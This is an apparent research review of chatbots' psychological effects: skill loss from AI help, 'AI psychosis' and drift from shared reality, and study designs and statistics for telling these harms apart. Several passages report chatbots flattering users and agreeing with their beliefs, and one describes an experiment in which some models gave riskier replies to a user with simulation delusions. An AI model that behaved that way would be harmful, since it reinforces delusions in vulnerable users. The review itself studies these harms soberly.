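Some studies measure people's mental effort while they use AI. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, cite that study as evidence that AI may reduce mental engagement and weaken later unaided work. But the study's sample was small, as Liu and colleagues note, and low engagement during a task does not prove that people have lost the ability to do it themselves.

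In a study published in September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of easy help with logic puzzles. They analysed data from 124 people who used five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle of the session, some could press a button labelled as AI help, which revealed the correct position of one object. Each press deducted a small fraction of a point, and the researchers randomly assigned some people a smaller deduction than others.

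When the three groups solved puzzles without help at the end, they were equally accurate. People who had been able to get help easily took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had the help button. Participants had improved on average, so easy access to help had at most slowed their learning. People who thought for longer before pressing the button improved more, but this was their choice, and the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement. The button also gave no explanations, so the study is a poor guide to chatbots that can explain things.

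AI does not always reduce motivation. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the undergraduates with access to AI rated the work as 11% more enjoyable, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

Whether people should let a tool do the work depends on what they will need later. The four programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who left everything to AI were the fastest but scored only 39% on the quiz. Working this way is a bad choice for someone who will maintain the code for years, but it may be a good one for someone who will never use Trio again. None of these studies followed people long enough to compare the time they saved with the problems later caused by what they hadn't learned.

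| Study | Skill at the start | What the study mainly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Most could already do the tasks | Short-term performance and willingness to try |
| Bastani and colleagues | Pupils were learning the material | Missed learning |
| Shen and Tamkin | Could program, but had never used Trio | Missed learning |
| Contractor and Reyes | Knew little about the topic | Learning, which increased |
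| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors | Possible decay of a skill |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced and less experienced doctors | Possible decay, which they did not find |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Could already write essays | Mental engagement during a task |
| Wu and colleagues | New to the puzzles | Speed of learning |

### From fifteen minutes to years of use

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which a brief effect could grow. People who are used to instant answers may start to find ordinary effort unusually slow and so be more likely to ask for help next time. They may also have fewer chances to discover what they can do alone. The experiments did not test either idea, and they measured performance only in the minutes after participants lost access to the chatbot.

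How far the effect could build up depends on how much of it survives from one session to the next. Suppose every session lowers unaided performance by 0.2 standard deviations, as in the second fraction experiment, and a share r of the accumulated effect is still there at the next session. The effect would then level off at:

long-run effect = 0.2 / (1 − r)

If nothing survives, the effect stays at 0.2 however many years a person uses the chatbot. If half survives, it levels off at 0.4. If 90% survives, it levels off at 2.0, which teachers and employers would almost certainly notice. A 15-minute experiment cannot measure r. The calculation also assumes that every session does the same damage, although people might learn to use the chatbot more carefully.

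*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted chatbot use or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. Poorer learning can still be visible after weeks, but the experiment does not show that the harm grows with each further use.

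Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for changes over nearly three years in data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. After ChatGPT's release, study time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

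The team then examined supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, that share would drop to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%, which strongly suggests that students were using AI on those tests. A general decline in mathematical ability would not easily explain both changes.

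The evidence that individual students learned less because they used AI is weaker. Rismanchian and colleagues did not know which students had used a chatbot, and the study times and test results came from separate sets of data. The decline on supervised tests could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Because the test results compare successive groups of students, the decline may reflect newer students never learning the material rather than earlier students forgetting it. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS.

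People who use AI heavily over several years seem to differ in how much their skills improve. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among programmers who used it in place of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. The programmers chose their own habits, so the less committed ones may have been more likely to stop practising. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a claim that AI raises or lowers skill across the whole population.

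### When losing a skill is a psychological harm

Losing a skill can be serious without being a psychological harm. Most people who can no longer do long division have suffered no harm of that kind. A doctor who loses skill and overlooks an adenoma harms the patient. A child who never learns fractions suffers an educational harm because, as Liu and colleagues point out, algebra depends on them.

Reliance on a chatbot is more reasonably called psychologically harmful when it causes distress or affects how a person copes beyond the task itself. A translator who uses a chatbot for routine contracts might know that her own translations have become slower, and practise before a job that requires her to work alone. She has made a choice she can reverse. A colleague might come to doubt every sentence he writes unaided, panic when the chatbot is down and refuse work he could once do. His loss is psychological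 even if his command of the language is intact.

A general loss of persistence would also qualify, since people need persistence for almost everything difficult they do. The closest evidence is how often people skipped problems, but these were the same kind of problem they had just been solving with a chatbot, and they received fixed pay with no penalty for giving up. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people who skipped a fraction problem would also give up sooner on a task that mattered to them.

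## Are acute episodes the far end of gradual changes?

Some gradual changes look like mild versions of what happens in an acute episode, though others, such as skipping a fraction problem, have little in common with psychosis. For example, a month of using a warm chatbot slightly strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious, and many of the delusions in the chat logs involved the same belief. The small shift and the delusions could differ only in degree, or they could be unrelated.

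According to the continuum hypothesis, chatbots slightly change how everyone thinks, for example towards false certainty or distrust of other people, and the most vulnerable or most exposed users cross a threshold into illness. If so, a small average effect in a trial would be a warning of rare crises. According to the separate-route hypothesis, acute episodes occur in people who are already becoming ill, perhaps because of a mood disorder, drugs or lost sleep. A chatbot may shape or worsen such an episode, but researchers could learn nothing about it from changes in average users.

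An interviewee in Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis* objected to dividing users into a small vulnerable group and everyone else. The interviewee gave wanting to feel kind as an example of a milder vulnerability, and said a chatbot will tell people they are kind even if their friends would disagree. Stevie Chancellor, who co-wrote the chat-log study, puts more weight on predisposition. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, she accepts that AI can start a downward spiral but says it does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

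### Drifting away from shared reality

Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues use the term "epistemic drift" for a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, quote this definition and suggest how it could happen. A user might begin to trust the chatbot more than outside sources, or dismiss mainstream knowledge as irrelevant compared with a private theory. The chatbot's constant agreement makes this easier because the user no longer hears the objections that friends would raise.

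As one safeguard, Morrin and colleagues propose that users write themselves a message in advance, which the chatbot would show them when they may be losing touch with reality (reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). This could help only if their thinking changes slowly enough for the system to detect it in time.

Nielsen and Osler argue that beliefs are only part of the problem. They describe an "existential drift", a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary to a person. People normally get their sense of a common world from others, who see it from their own position and sometimes correct them. A chatbot seems to offer a second point of view but has none, so its agreement can make a private world feel shared.

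Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues' emails contain coded messages, and he discusses the emails with a chatbot every evening. In epistemic drift, he becomes surer of his theory and less willing to believe anyone who doubts it. In existential drift, the office itself starts to feel full of signals. He may notice that others no longer see the office as he does, or the chatbot's company may keep him from noticing how isolated he has become.

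Neither kind of drift has to involve a delusion. Nielsen and Osler compare existential drift to what happens in conspiracy groups and cults, and do not regard it as an illness in itself. In psychosis, by contrast, a person can no longer set the unusual perspective aside and see it as others would. Nielsen and Osler suspect that drift contributes to some psychotic episodes, probably only in people with other predispositions. They call their account speculative and do not propose a way to measure drift.

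If the continuum hypothesis is right, there should be many people between ordinary use and illness. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a "subclinical zone", in which users become preoccupied with ideas from their conversations, often with a sense of discovery. The paper mentions online "spiral" networks, whose members, estimated to number in the thousands, treat chatbot output about consciousness and spiritual awakening as revelation. But these networks are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because many members may hold such beliefs for years without becoming ill.

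### How a small shift could produce many cases

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose showed how a change too small for individuals to notice can matter to a population. Doctors usually ask whether a patient has a disease. Rose's *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* (1993) suggests asking how much of it the patient has, because scores for depression or dementia form a continuum and the cutoff is only a convenience for deciding whom to treat. When the whole population's scores shift, the number of people beyond the cutoff changes.

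Suppose a trait follows a bell curve, and people are ill if they score more than two standard deviations above the original average. If everyone's score then shifts upwards by s standard deviations:

share above the cutoff = 1 − Φ(2 − s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. With no shift, 2.3% of people are above the cutoff. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises the share to 2.9%. In a population of a million, cases would rise from about 22,800 to 28,700, an increase of about a quarter. Hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves, and 54% of people would score above the old average instead of 50%. The proportional increase is larger for rarer conditions. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, the same shift would produce 38% more cases.

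Rose and Day tested the idea in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), using data from 52 populations in 32 countries. The correlation between a population's average and its share of extreme cases was 0.97 for alcohol intake and 0.85 for blood pressure. Rose later reported a correlation of 0.92 across UK regions for the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test for psychological distress.

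These correlations are high partly because the average and the number of extreme cases are calculated from the same measurements. They are good evidence that distributions tend to shift as a whole, but none of them concerns psychosis.

Applying the calculation to chatbots requires several assumptions. A single continuous trait must underlie both the mild changes and the illness, and it must follow a bell curve even far from the average. The cutoff must stay fixed, and the shift must last. Everyone must shift by the same amount, including the people closest to the cutoff. The invented examples in the table show how much the result depends on this last assumption.

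| What changes | Average shift | Share above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.3% |
| Everyone shifts by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 | 2.9% |
| A random tenth of people shift by a full standard deviation | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| Only people below the average shift, by 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.3% |
| Scores spread out by 5% around the same average | 0 | 2.8% |

A trial that compared only averages would find the same effect in three of these examples, although the number of cases differs widely. It would find no effect in the last one, where only the spread widens, despite almost a quarter more cases. *The Idea of Uniform Change* (Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian, 2016) found considerable evidence that the spread of body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, has widened within populations over time. Chatbots could similarly widen the spread of certainty if most users discounted flattery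 and a few believed it.

The assumption of a bell curve is doubtful too. Buck and Maheux gave young US adults a questionnaire on early symptoms of psychosis and the distress they cause. Among the 846 who had used generative AI, the average score was 13.9 and the standard deviation was 17.1. A bell curve with these values would put a fifth of people below zero, which is impossible on this scale. Most people have low scores and a few have very high ones. An underlying vulnerability might still follow a bell curve, but the questionnaire does not measure it directly.

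### What the number of patients implies

Rose's calculation also gives a rough test of the continuum hypothesis. The rate of 26.6 first psychotic disorders per 100,000 adults a year corresponds to a cutoff about 3.46 standard deviations above average vulnerability to psychosis. If chatbots raised everyone's vulnerability by 0.1 standard deviations, a city with a million working-age adults would have about 384 new cases a year instead of 266, an increase psychiatrists would very probably have noticed.

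A shift of 0.01 would add only about 10 cases, too few to notice, so a shift that small could have occurred without a wave of patients. The calculation is crude because it treats a yearly rate as a fixed share of the population and assumes that all adults use chatbots.

The trials found average effects larger than 0.01 standard deviations, such as the shift of 0.19 towards preferring AI for personal advice. That preference is different from vulnerability to psychosis, but if about a twentieth of the shift carried over to vulnerability, it would produce roughly the 10 extra cases.

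### Whether psychosis lies on one scale

Many people have mild psychotic experiences, such as occasionally hearing a voice, and never need treatment. *Testing extra-linearity across a psychosis continuum* explains how researchers look for a break between these experiences and illness. They check whether a risk factor's influence rises steadily with severity or jumps at some point.

The evidence does not settle whether acute episodes are the far end of gradual changes. *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis*, a systematic review of research on healthy people who hear voices, found little support for a strict division between the well and the ill, but its evidence fitted fully continuous and partly continuous models about equally well. *Auditory Verbal Hallucinations in Persons With and Without a Need for Care* cites emerging evidence of two hidden groups, one liable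 to psychosis and one not. If these groups exist, two people who hear voices equally often could face very different risks of psychosis. Linscott and van Os, in *An updated and conservative systematic review and meta-analysis of epidemiological evidence*, likewise use a model in which mild experiences resemble symptoms of illness and can persist, without assuming that everyone belongs to one continuous population.

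If only some users are prone to psychosis, Rose's calculation applies at most to them. Suppose they make up 5% of users, and a chatbot shifts them by half a standard deviation but doesn't affect anyone else. The average shift across all users would be 0.025 standard deviations, far too small for a trial with a few hundred people to detect. Mild changes and crises would be connected within the prone group, but the average user's response would be a poor guide to the danger.

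### Predictions and known cases

| | Continuum hypothesis | Separate-route hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Time course | Smaller changes build up before the crisis | Signs of illness appear before or together with a jump in use |
| Dose | Risk rises with exposure, even among people who were well at the start | Use rises because the illness is developing |
| Prior illness | Vulnerable people cross first, but heavy exposure can also affect others | Almost every patient has a history or early signs of illness |
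| Recovery after stopping | Giving up the chatbot helps, even without other treatment | Recovery depends on treatment or the natural course of the illness |
| Differences between populations | Places with more mild changes also have more crises | Mild changes and crises vary independently |

The prediction about populations is adapted from one in Van Os, Hanssen and colleagues' *Prevalence of psychotic disorder and community level of psychotic symptoms*. They reasoned that if psychosis lies on a continuum, urban and rural areas with different rates of illness should differ similarly in milder symptoms.

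The time courses of the known cases are mixed evidence, ranging from eight weeks of deepening use in the man writing a thesis to a couple of sleepless nights in the San Francisco patient. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the cases Morrin and colleagues collected are acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions begin suddenly and clear up within weeks or days. A sudden onset fits better with acute episodes arising separately from gradual changes, but it does not rule out a gradual lead-up, since a person could trust others a little less each month and then become deluded in one night.

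Chat logs contain some signs that harmless ideas can grow into delusions. Mehta and colleagues note that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere belief. In their model, however, the chatbot's accumulated influence on a user tended to stay elevated for only about nine of the user's messages. This build-up happens within a conversation and could take less than an hour, so it is weak evidence about whether people drift over months.

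Buck and Maheux found that people who used AI several times a day scored much higher for psychosis risk than less frequent users (d = 0.54). Both hypotheses predict this, because people might also use chatbots more as they become unwell. Comparing all users with non-users should show whether everyone shifts. Users scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher, but the survey included only 106 non-users, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.15 lower to 0.25 higher. The survey cannot rule out even the shift of 0.1 that would have filled psychiatric wards.

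Most of the first-episode patients at Vanderbilt had taken psychiatric medication before, which fits both the separate route and a small uniform shift. If everyone shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the only people who newly cross the cutoff are those who were already within 0.1 standard deviations of it, so nearly all the new patients would have been close to illness beforehand. Someone who began at the average would need a shift of several standard deviations, so a psychotic episode in a truly low-risk user would point to an unusually strong individual reaction.

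Recovery is even harder to interpret. Patients who stop using a chatbot often do so when they enter hospital, where they also sleep more and may receive medication. None of the case reports describes a patient who changed only their chatbot use.

### Differences between users

Buck and Maheux also asked about experiences with AI that resemble delusions. Among users at elevated risk of psychosis, 28.2% agreed that AI can reveal "the truth that I am a special, unique, or powerful person", compared with 8.8% of those at low risk. Because the low-risk group was larger, it still accounted for 53 of the 121 people who agreed. Rose made a similar point about illness, that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. But agreeing with such a statement is far from having a delusion, and some respondents may simply have been flattered.

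Across all users, people with more early symptoms of psychosis reported more of these experiences (r = 0.40). The correlation was 0.28 within the elevated-risk group and only 0.11 within the low-risk group. The low-risk group covers a much narrower range of symptom scores, which by itself lowers a correlation, so the weaker correlation there is not clear evidence of a break in the continuum.

Equally vulnerable people can also have very different exposure to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so it behaves differently with the same person at the 500th interaction than at the 10th. The paper also distinguishes bursts of use from steady use. A student who talks to a chatbot for 20 hours over one weekend may face a different risk from one who spreads the same 20 hours over a term.

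An experiment by Nicholls and colleagues suggests that a longer conversation could raise the risk with one model and lower it with another. A researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and recorded 116 turns of conversation with a chatbot. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and had human raters judge the replies to new messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies and tended to get worse with more history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant tended to intervene more firmly. The experiment did not measure how the replies affect people.

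The chatbot's influence seems to vary in strength even among people who became deluded. In Mehta and colleagues' model, it was about three times as strong for a user one standard deviation above average as for a user one standard deviation below. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on 19 participants.

These differences favour a mixture of the two hypotheses, in which a chatbot acts on a vulnerability that most users lack. Mehta and colleagues note that unusual beliefs are fairly common, and that clinical delusions differ in being more preoccupying, more distressing and more firmly held. A chatbot that kept returning to an unusual belief could make it more preoccupying and more firmly held. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) similarly proposes that growing dependence on a chatbot can interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis.

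On this mixed view, chatbots could seriously harm a few people even though trials have had null results. If one user in 1,000 would react badly to a sycophantic chatbot, a group of 340 volunteers would include no such person about 71% of the time.

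## Which study designs could tell these harms apart?

Acute episodes and gradual changes need different study designs, mainly because acute episodes are too rare for most trials to detect. Researchers can calculate how many volunteers they would need to study each type of harm.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. To compare two group averages, they need:

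people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a shift of d = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group.

A crisis either happens or does not, so the calculation for crises uses the risk in each group, p₁ and p₂:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose an event happens to 25 in every 100,000 people a year, close to the background rate of first psychotic disorders, and chatbot use doubles that rate. A trial would need to follow about 94,000 people per group for a year to detect the increase.

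| What the trial should detect | Length of trial | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| An average shift of 0.1 standard deviations | Any | 1,570 |
| An average shift of 0.05 standard deviations | Any | 6,300 |
| A rise from 25 to 50 cases per 100,000 a year | One year | 94,000 |
| The same rise | Four weeks | 1.2 million |
| A rise from 25 to 26 cases per 100,000 a year | One year | 40 million |

For rare events, the number of cases matters more than the number of volunteers. The year-long trial would produce about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other, and a four-week trial would need as many cases in much less time. The largest of the month-long trials followed 2,028 British adults, and the chance that any of them would develop a first psychotic disorder in that time by coincidence was about 4%. Finding no cases in a trial of that size would therefore be no evidence that chatbots do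 not cause such disorders.

Researchers could need far fewer participants if they recruited people already at high risk. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses a clinical staging model in which people with moderate early symptoms have an 11% risk of developing psychosis. Giving half of such a group a chatbot that might make them worse would be unethical, but researchers could offer half of them a protective measure, such as a limit on night-time use. About 390 people per group would be enough to detect a halving of the risk. The result would be a poor guide to the risk for healthy users.

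Researchers could also measure smaller changes that might lead to a crisis. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposes experiments that track volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they talk to a chatbot, alongside case reports and interviews with patients. He is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but says his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. The experiments could test steps that might lead to psychosis, but would stop well short of psychosis itself.

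### Starting from the people who became ill

A case-control study begins with people who have had the crisis and compares their past chatbot use with that of similar people who have not. Suppose 5.5% of healthy adults are heavy users of AI for mental health concerns, as in the US survey of October 2025. If heavy use doubled the odds of psychosis, a case-control study could detect the increase with about 470 patients and 470 healthy people, whereas the year-long trial would need 188,000 people.

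The drawback is that people choose how much to use a chatbot. Heavy users in that survey were much more likely to have had suicidal thoughts, so they would probably have more crises even without chatbots. Patients who have read about AI psychosis may also remember their chatbot use better than healthy people do. Chat logs would solve the memory problem but would not remove the differences between the groups.

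Researchers can avoid many of these differences by comparing each patient with themselves at another time. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such self-controlled designs from drug safety research. In one example, a case-crossover study, researchers examined whether the antibiotic clarithromycin triggers heart attacks. They compared each patient's use of the drug in the 14 days before the heart attack with their use in up to 100 earlier periods of the same length. If patients took the drug more often just before the attack than at other times, it may have been a trigger.

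In a hypothetical chatbot study of this kind, researchers collect the chatbot logs of 200 patients with a first episode of psychosis or mania. They check each patient's logs for a nighttime session of three hours or more, first in the week before the episode and then in a week two months earlier.

| | Long session in the earlier week | No long session in the earlier week |
|---|---|---|
| Long session in the week before the episode | 30 | 48 |
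| No long session in the week before the episode | 16 | 106 |

The 30 patients who had long sessions in both weeks, and the 106 who had none in either, do not help to show whether timing matters. The estimate comes from the other 64:

odds ratio = 48 / 16 = 3.0 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.3)

Genes, childhood trauma and personality cannot explain this result, because they were the same in both weeks, but early illness can. A person who is becoming manic sleeps little and may talk to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. Suppose that in 32 of the 48 patients, the illness had already begun and had caused the long sessions. Without it, those patients would have had no long session in either week. The ratio would be 16 / 16 = 1, so a chatbot with no effect would have appeared to triple the odds.

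Researchers can reduce this bias by dating the illness from its first signs rather than from hospital admission, and by leaving out the days just before those signs. But relatives may disagree by weeks about when a patient began to change, and leaving out too many days would also remove any chatbot sessions that caused harm.

Good records of sleep, drug use and stress would help researchers separate their effects from those of chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a paper on clinical risks, advises clinicians to ask whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Researchers could then compare sleepless weeks that included long chatbot sessions with sleepless weeks that didn't. But the chatbot may have caused the sleeplessness, in which case treating lost sleep as a separate explanation would hide part of the harm.

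Another problem is that if everyone uses chatbots more each month, long sessions will be more common in the later week even among people who stay well. A case-time-control study corrects for this by making the same comparison in healthy people. If 22 of them had a long session only in the later week and 20 only in the earlier one, the trend alone would give a ratio of 1.1. Dividing the patients' ratio of 3.0 by 1.1 gives 2.7. The correction works only if use would have risen equally fast among the patients, and people who are becoming ill may well increase their use faster.

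Daily habits are hard to study this way. Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug continuously for at least 60 days. The drug multiplied the rate of illness by 4.0, but the standard analysis gave odds ratios of up to 7.8. A different analysis removed this error. For chatbots, studying unusual bursts of use would be safer than studying use in general, since many people use a chatbot every day.

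A self-controlled case series works in the other direction. It starts from a period of exposure and compares how often crises happen inside and outside that period. Suppose 120 patients each had one episode during a year in which they also started using a companion app. If 20 of the episodes fell in the first month of use and 100 in the other eleven months, the rate ratio would be:

(20 / 1) / (100 / 11) = 2.2

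Whitaker, Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the assumptions of the self-controlled case series method*, examine two key assumptions: that an event does not change later exposure, and that it does not change how long researchers can observe the person. Both are doubtful for chatbots. After her second episode, the San Francisco patient planned to use ChatGPT only for work, and a suicide ends the observation. People may also install a companion app because they are becoming ill, so the self-controlled case series does not avoid reverse causation either.

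### Where the data on acute episodes could come from

Researchers need both hospital records, which show who became ill and when, and AI companies' data, which show who was using a chatbot and when. Health records alone contain little about chatbots, which limited the search by Bergson and colleagues. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, calls for documentation standards that would make AI use searchable in patients' charts.

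Company data can cover far more people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated methods to analyse over 3 million conversations for emotional content, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A random sample could easily include very few of these users, so researchers should recruit additional heavy users.

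Researchers would have to link the health and usage records of about 800,000 ordinary users to find 200 new cases of psychosis in a year. They could get a similar number of logs by asking hospital patients to share their chats, as the teams in San Francisco and at Stanford plan to do. This approach requires far fewer people and is easier to justify on privacy grounds. But patients who are still deluded may refuse, and those who blame the chatbot may be especially willing to share.

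Regulators also collect reports of suspected drug side effects from doctors and patients. A similar system for chatbots could give early warning, for instance if reports of mania jumped in the week after a model update. But it could not measure risk. A product with 300 reports could be safer than one with 100 if it had ten times as many users, and a widely publicised lawsuit could double the number of reports without any change in the number of crises.

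The self-controlled designs are of little use for gradual harms. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for new researchers, recommends them for brief exposures and abrupt outcomes, and advises against them when the exposure is long or the outcome develops slowly. For example, if a student gradually loses the ability to write an essay, nobody can identify the week when it happened.

### Measuring change that has no starting date

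Randomised trials can detect gradual changes, but most chatbot trials have been too short to do so. Control groups are especially important in longer trials because participants' lives have more time to change for other reasons. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a well-being app called Flourish at several institutions. Loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among people who had the app. Without a control group, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from the app.

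The researchers also analysed all participants in their assigned groups, however much each person used the app. This intention-to-treat analysis prevents the selection problem that distorted the first fraction experiment, but it also makes the effect look smaller. If only half of a group uses a chatbot as instructed, an effect of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.05 across the group, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it.

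In a year-long trial, many people in a control group would use chatbots anyway, so it may be more practical to recruit heavy users and randomly ask half of them to cut down, for example to 30 minutes a day. This would be easier to defend to an ethics committee than assigning people to hundreds of hours of conversation. A randomised limit would test the effect of heavy use directly, which the trial by Fang and colleagues did not. Researchers would have to track all the chatbots a person uses, since someone who reaches the limit on one can switch to another.

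A complete break from chatbots can help separate dependence from lost skill. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers, participants went without language models and made an entry whenever they wanted to use one. They recorded the task, its difficulty, how they felt, their stress on a scale from 1 to 5 and how they would manage without help. Each day they reflected on how efficient and satisfied they had been.

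Diaries like these can reveal what people miss during a break from the chatbot. To learn whether people have lost a skill, researchers should also test them several times during the break and compare them with people who keep using the chatbot. A programmer who is slow on the first day but back to normal within a week was probably out of the habit of working alone. One who is still making mistakes that are new for her after a month is more likely to have lost some of her skill. A programmer who does well on every test but feels anxious throughout may be dependent without having lost any ability.

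Frequent questions can also help establish the order of events. Researchers could ask participants every evening about their sleep, mood, time with other people and time with a chatbot. If bad nights usually come before long chatbot sessions, poor sleep may be leading to chatbot use. If the long sessions usually come first, the chatbot may be keeping people awake. A survey about the past year would miss this order.

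In panel studies, researchers ask similar questions at longer intervals, but a simple analysis can confuse differences between people with changes within them. Suppose Anna usually talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes a day and scores 60 on a loneliness scale, while Ben talks for five minutes and scores 30. Higher chatbot use goes with greater loneliness in this pair, although neither person has changed. Researchers learn more by testing whether Anna becomes lonelier than usual after months in which she uses the chatbot more than usual.

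A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model makes this comparison for everyone at once. It estimates each person's stable average and then analyses the deviations from it:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × chatbot use last time + other influences

All three measurements are deviations from the person's own average. If b is above zero, people tend to become lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual. A matching equation for chatbot use tests whether people use a chatbot more than usual after being lonelier than usual. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this approach adjusts for stable differences between people, even unmeasured ones, as long as their influence stays constant.

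The model needs at least three rounds of data, according to *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis*, which uses it. The study of Character.AI users had only two rounds, so it could not make this separation. Folk and Dunn had four, spaced four months apart. PsyPost reports that 979 of the 2,149 people who answered at least once completed all four surveys. Emotional isolation also predicted later chatbot use, so each may influence the other.

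Major life events between surveys remain a problem. Folk and Dunn asked about several, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent, but no questionnaire can cover them all. Surveys four months apart would also probably miss a brief effect, for example if chatbot use made people lonelier for only a week.

Some harms take much longer to appear. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils followed for 30 months. Among pupils who used AI, homework scores rose by 18% while closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. A study that measured only homework would have found a benefit. Following the same pupils over a long period can show when such a gap opens, but pupils who turn to AI may be losing interest in school for other reasons, which could also lower their exam scores.

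### When the company changes the chatbot

A company sometimes changes or withdraws a chatbot on a date unrelated to any particular user's health, which creates a natural experiment. For example, insomnia may lead someone to use ChatGPT all night, but it can't cause OpenAI to withdraw a model.

The clearest examples concern GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, then restored it after users protested. The company retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu collected 61,846 posts about the model on X and found that users wanted to keep it for practical as well as emotional reasons.

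Researchers could use the two withdrawals to test for two kinds of harm. If losing a companion causes crises, the number of crises should have risen within days. If GPT-4o's agreeableness had been contributing to delusions, its users should have developed fewer new delusions over the following months, compared with users of other chatbots. Both could be true, but a study that covered only the first two weeks would find only the harm from withdrawal.

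These dates don't mark exactly when users were affected. People had notice of the second withdrawal, so they had time to prepare, and some of the distress probably came before 13 February. From late September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so people who selected GPT-4o that autumn were not always talking to it.

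*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who grieved after the August withdrawal, including one "in full grief mode". The researcher, Huiqian Lai, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts over nine days, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. These posts are good evidence that some people felt real grief, but not of how common it was, because users who did not mind the change had little reason to join a protest.

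Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, looked for a wider pattern. They catalogued 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, including the loss of GPT-4o, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. For each change, they compared the 90 days before with the 14 days after, using an interrupted time series:

expected level = baseline + existing trend + changes in other forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

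The other forums were about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They help account for outside events, such as distressing news that affects all of Reddit. Programs then classified each post or comment by whether its wording was typical of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts or other kinds of distress.

After an average disruption, the odds of anxious language rose by 10.1%, of stressed language by 5.8% and of suicidal language by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before (an invented figure), about 2.2% would afterwards. The uncertainty range for suicidal language includes no change. Suicidal language rose more after disruptions that took away something users needed to continue the relationship than after other disruptions. Stressed language declined over the following days.

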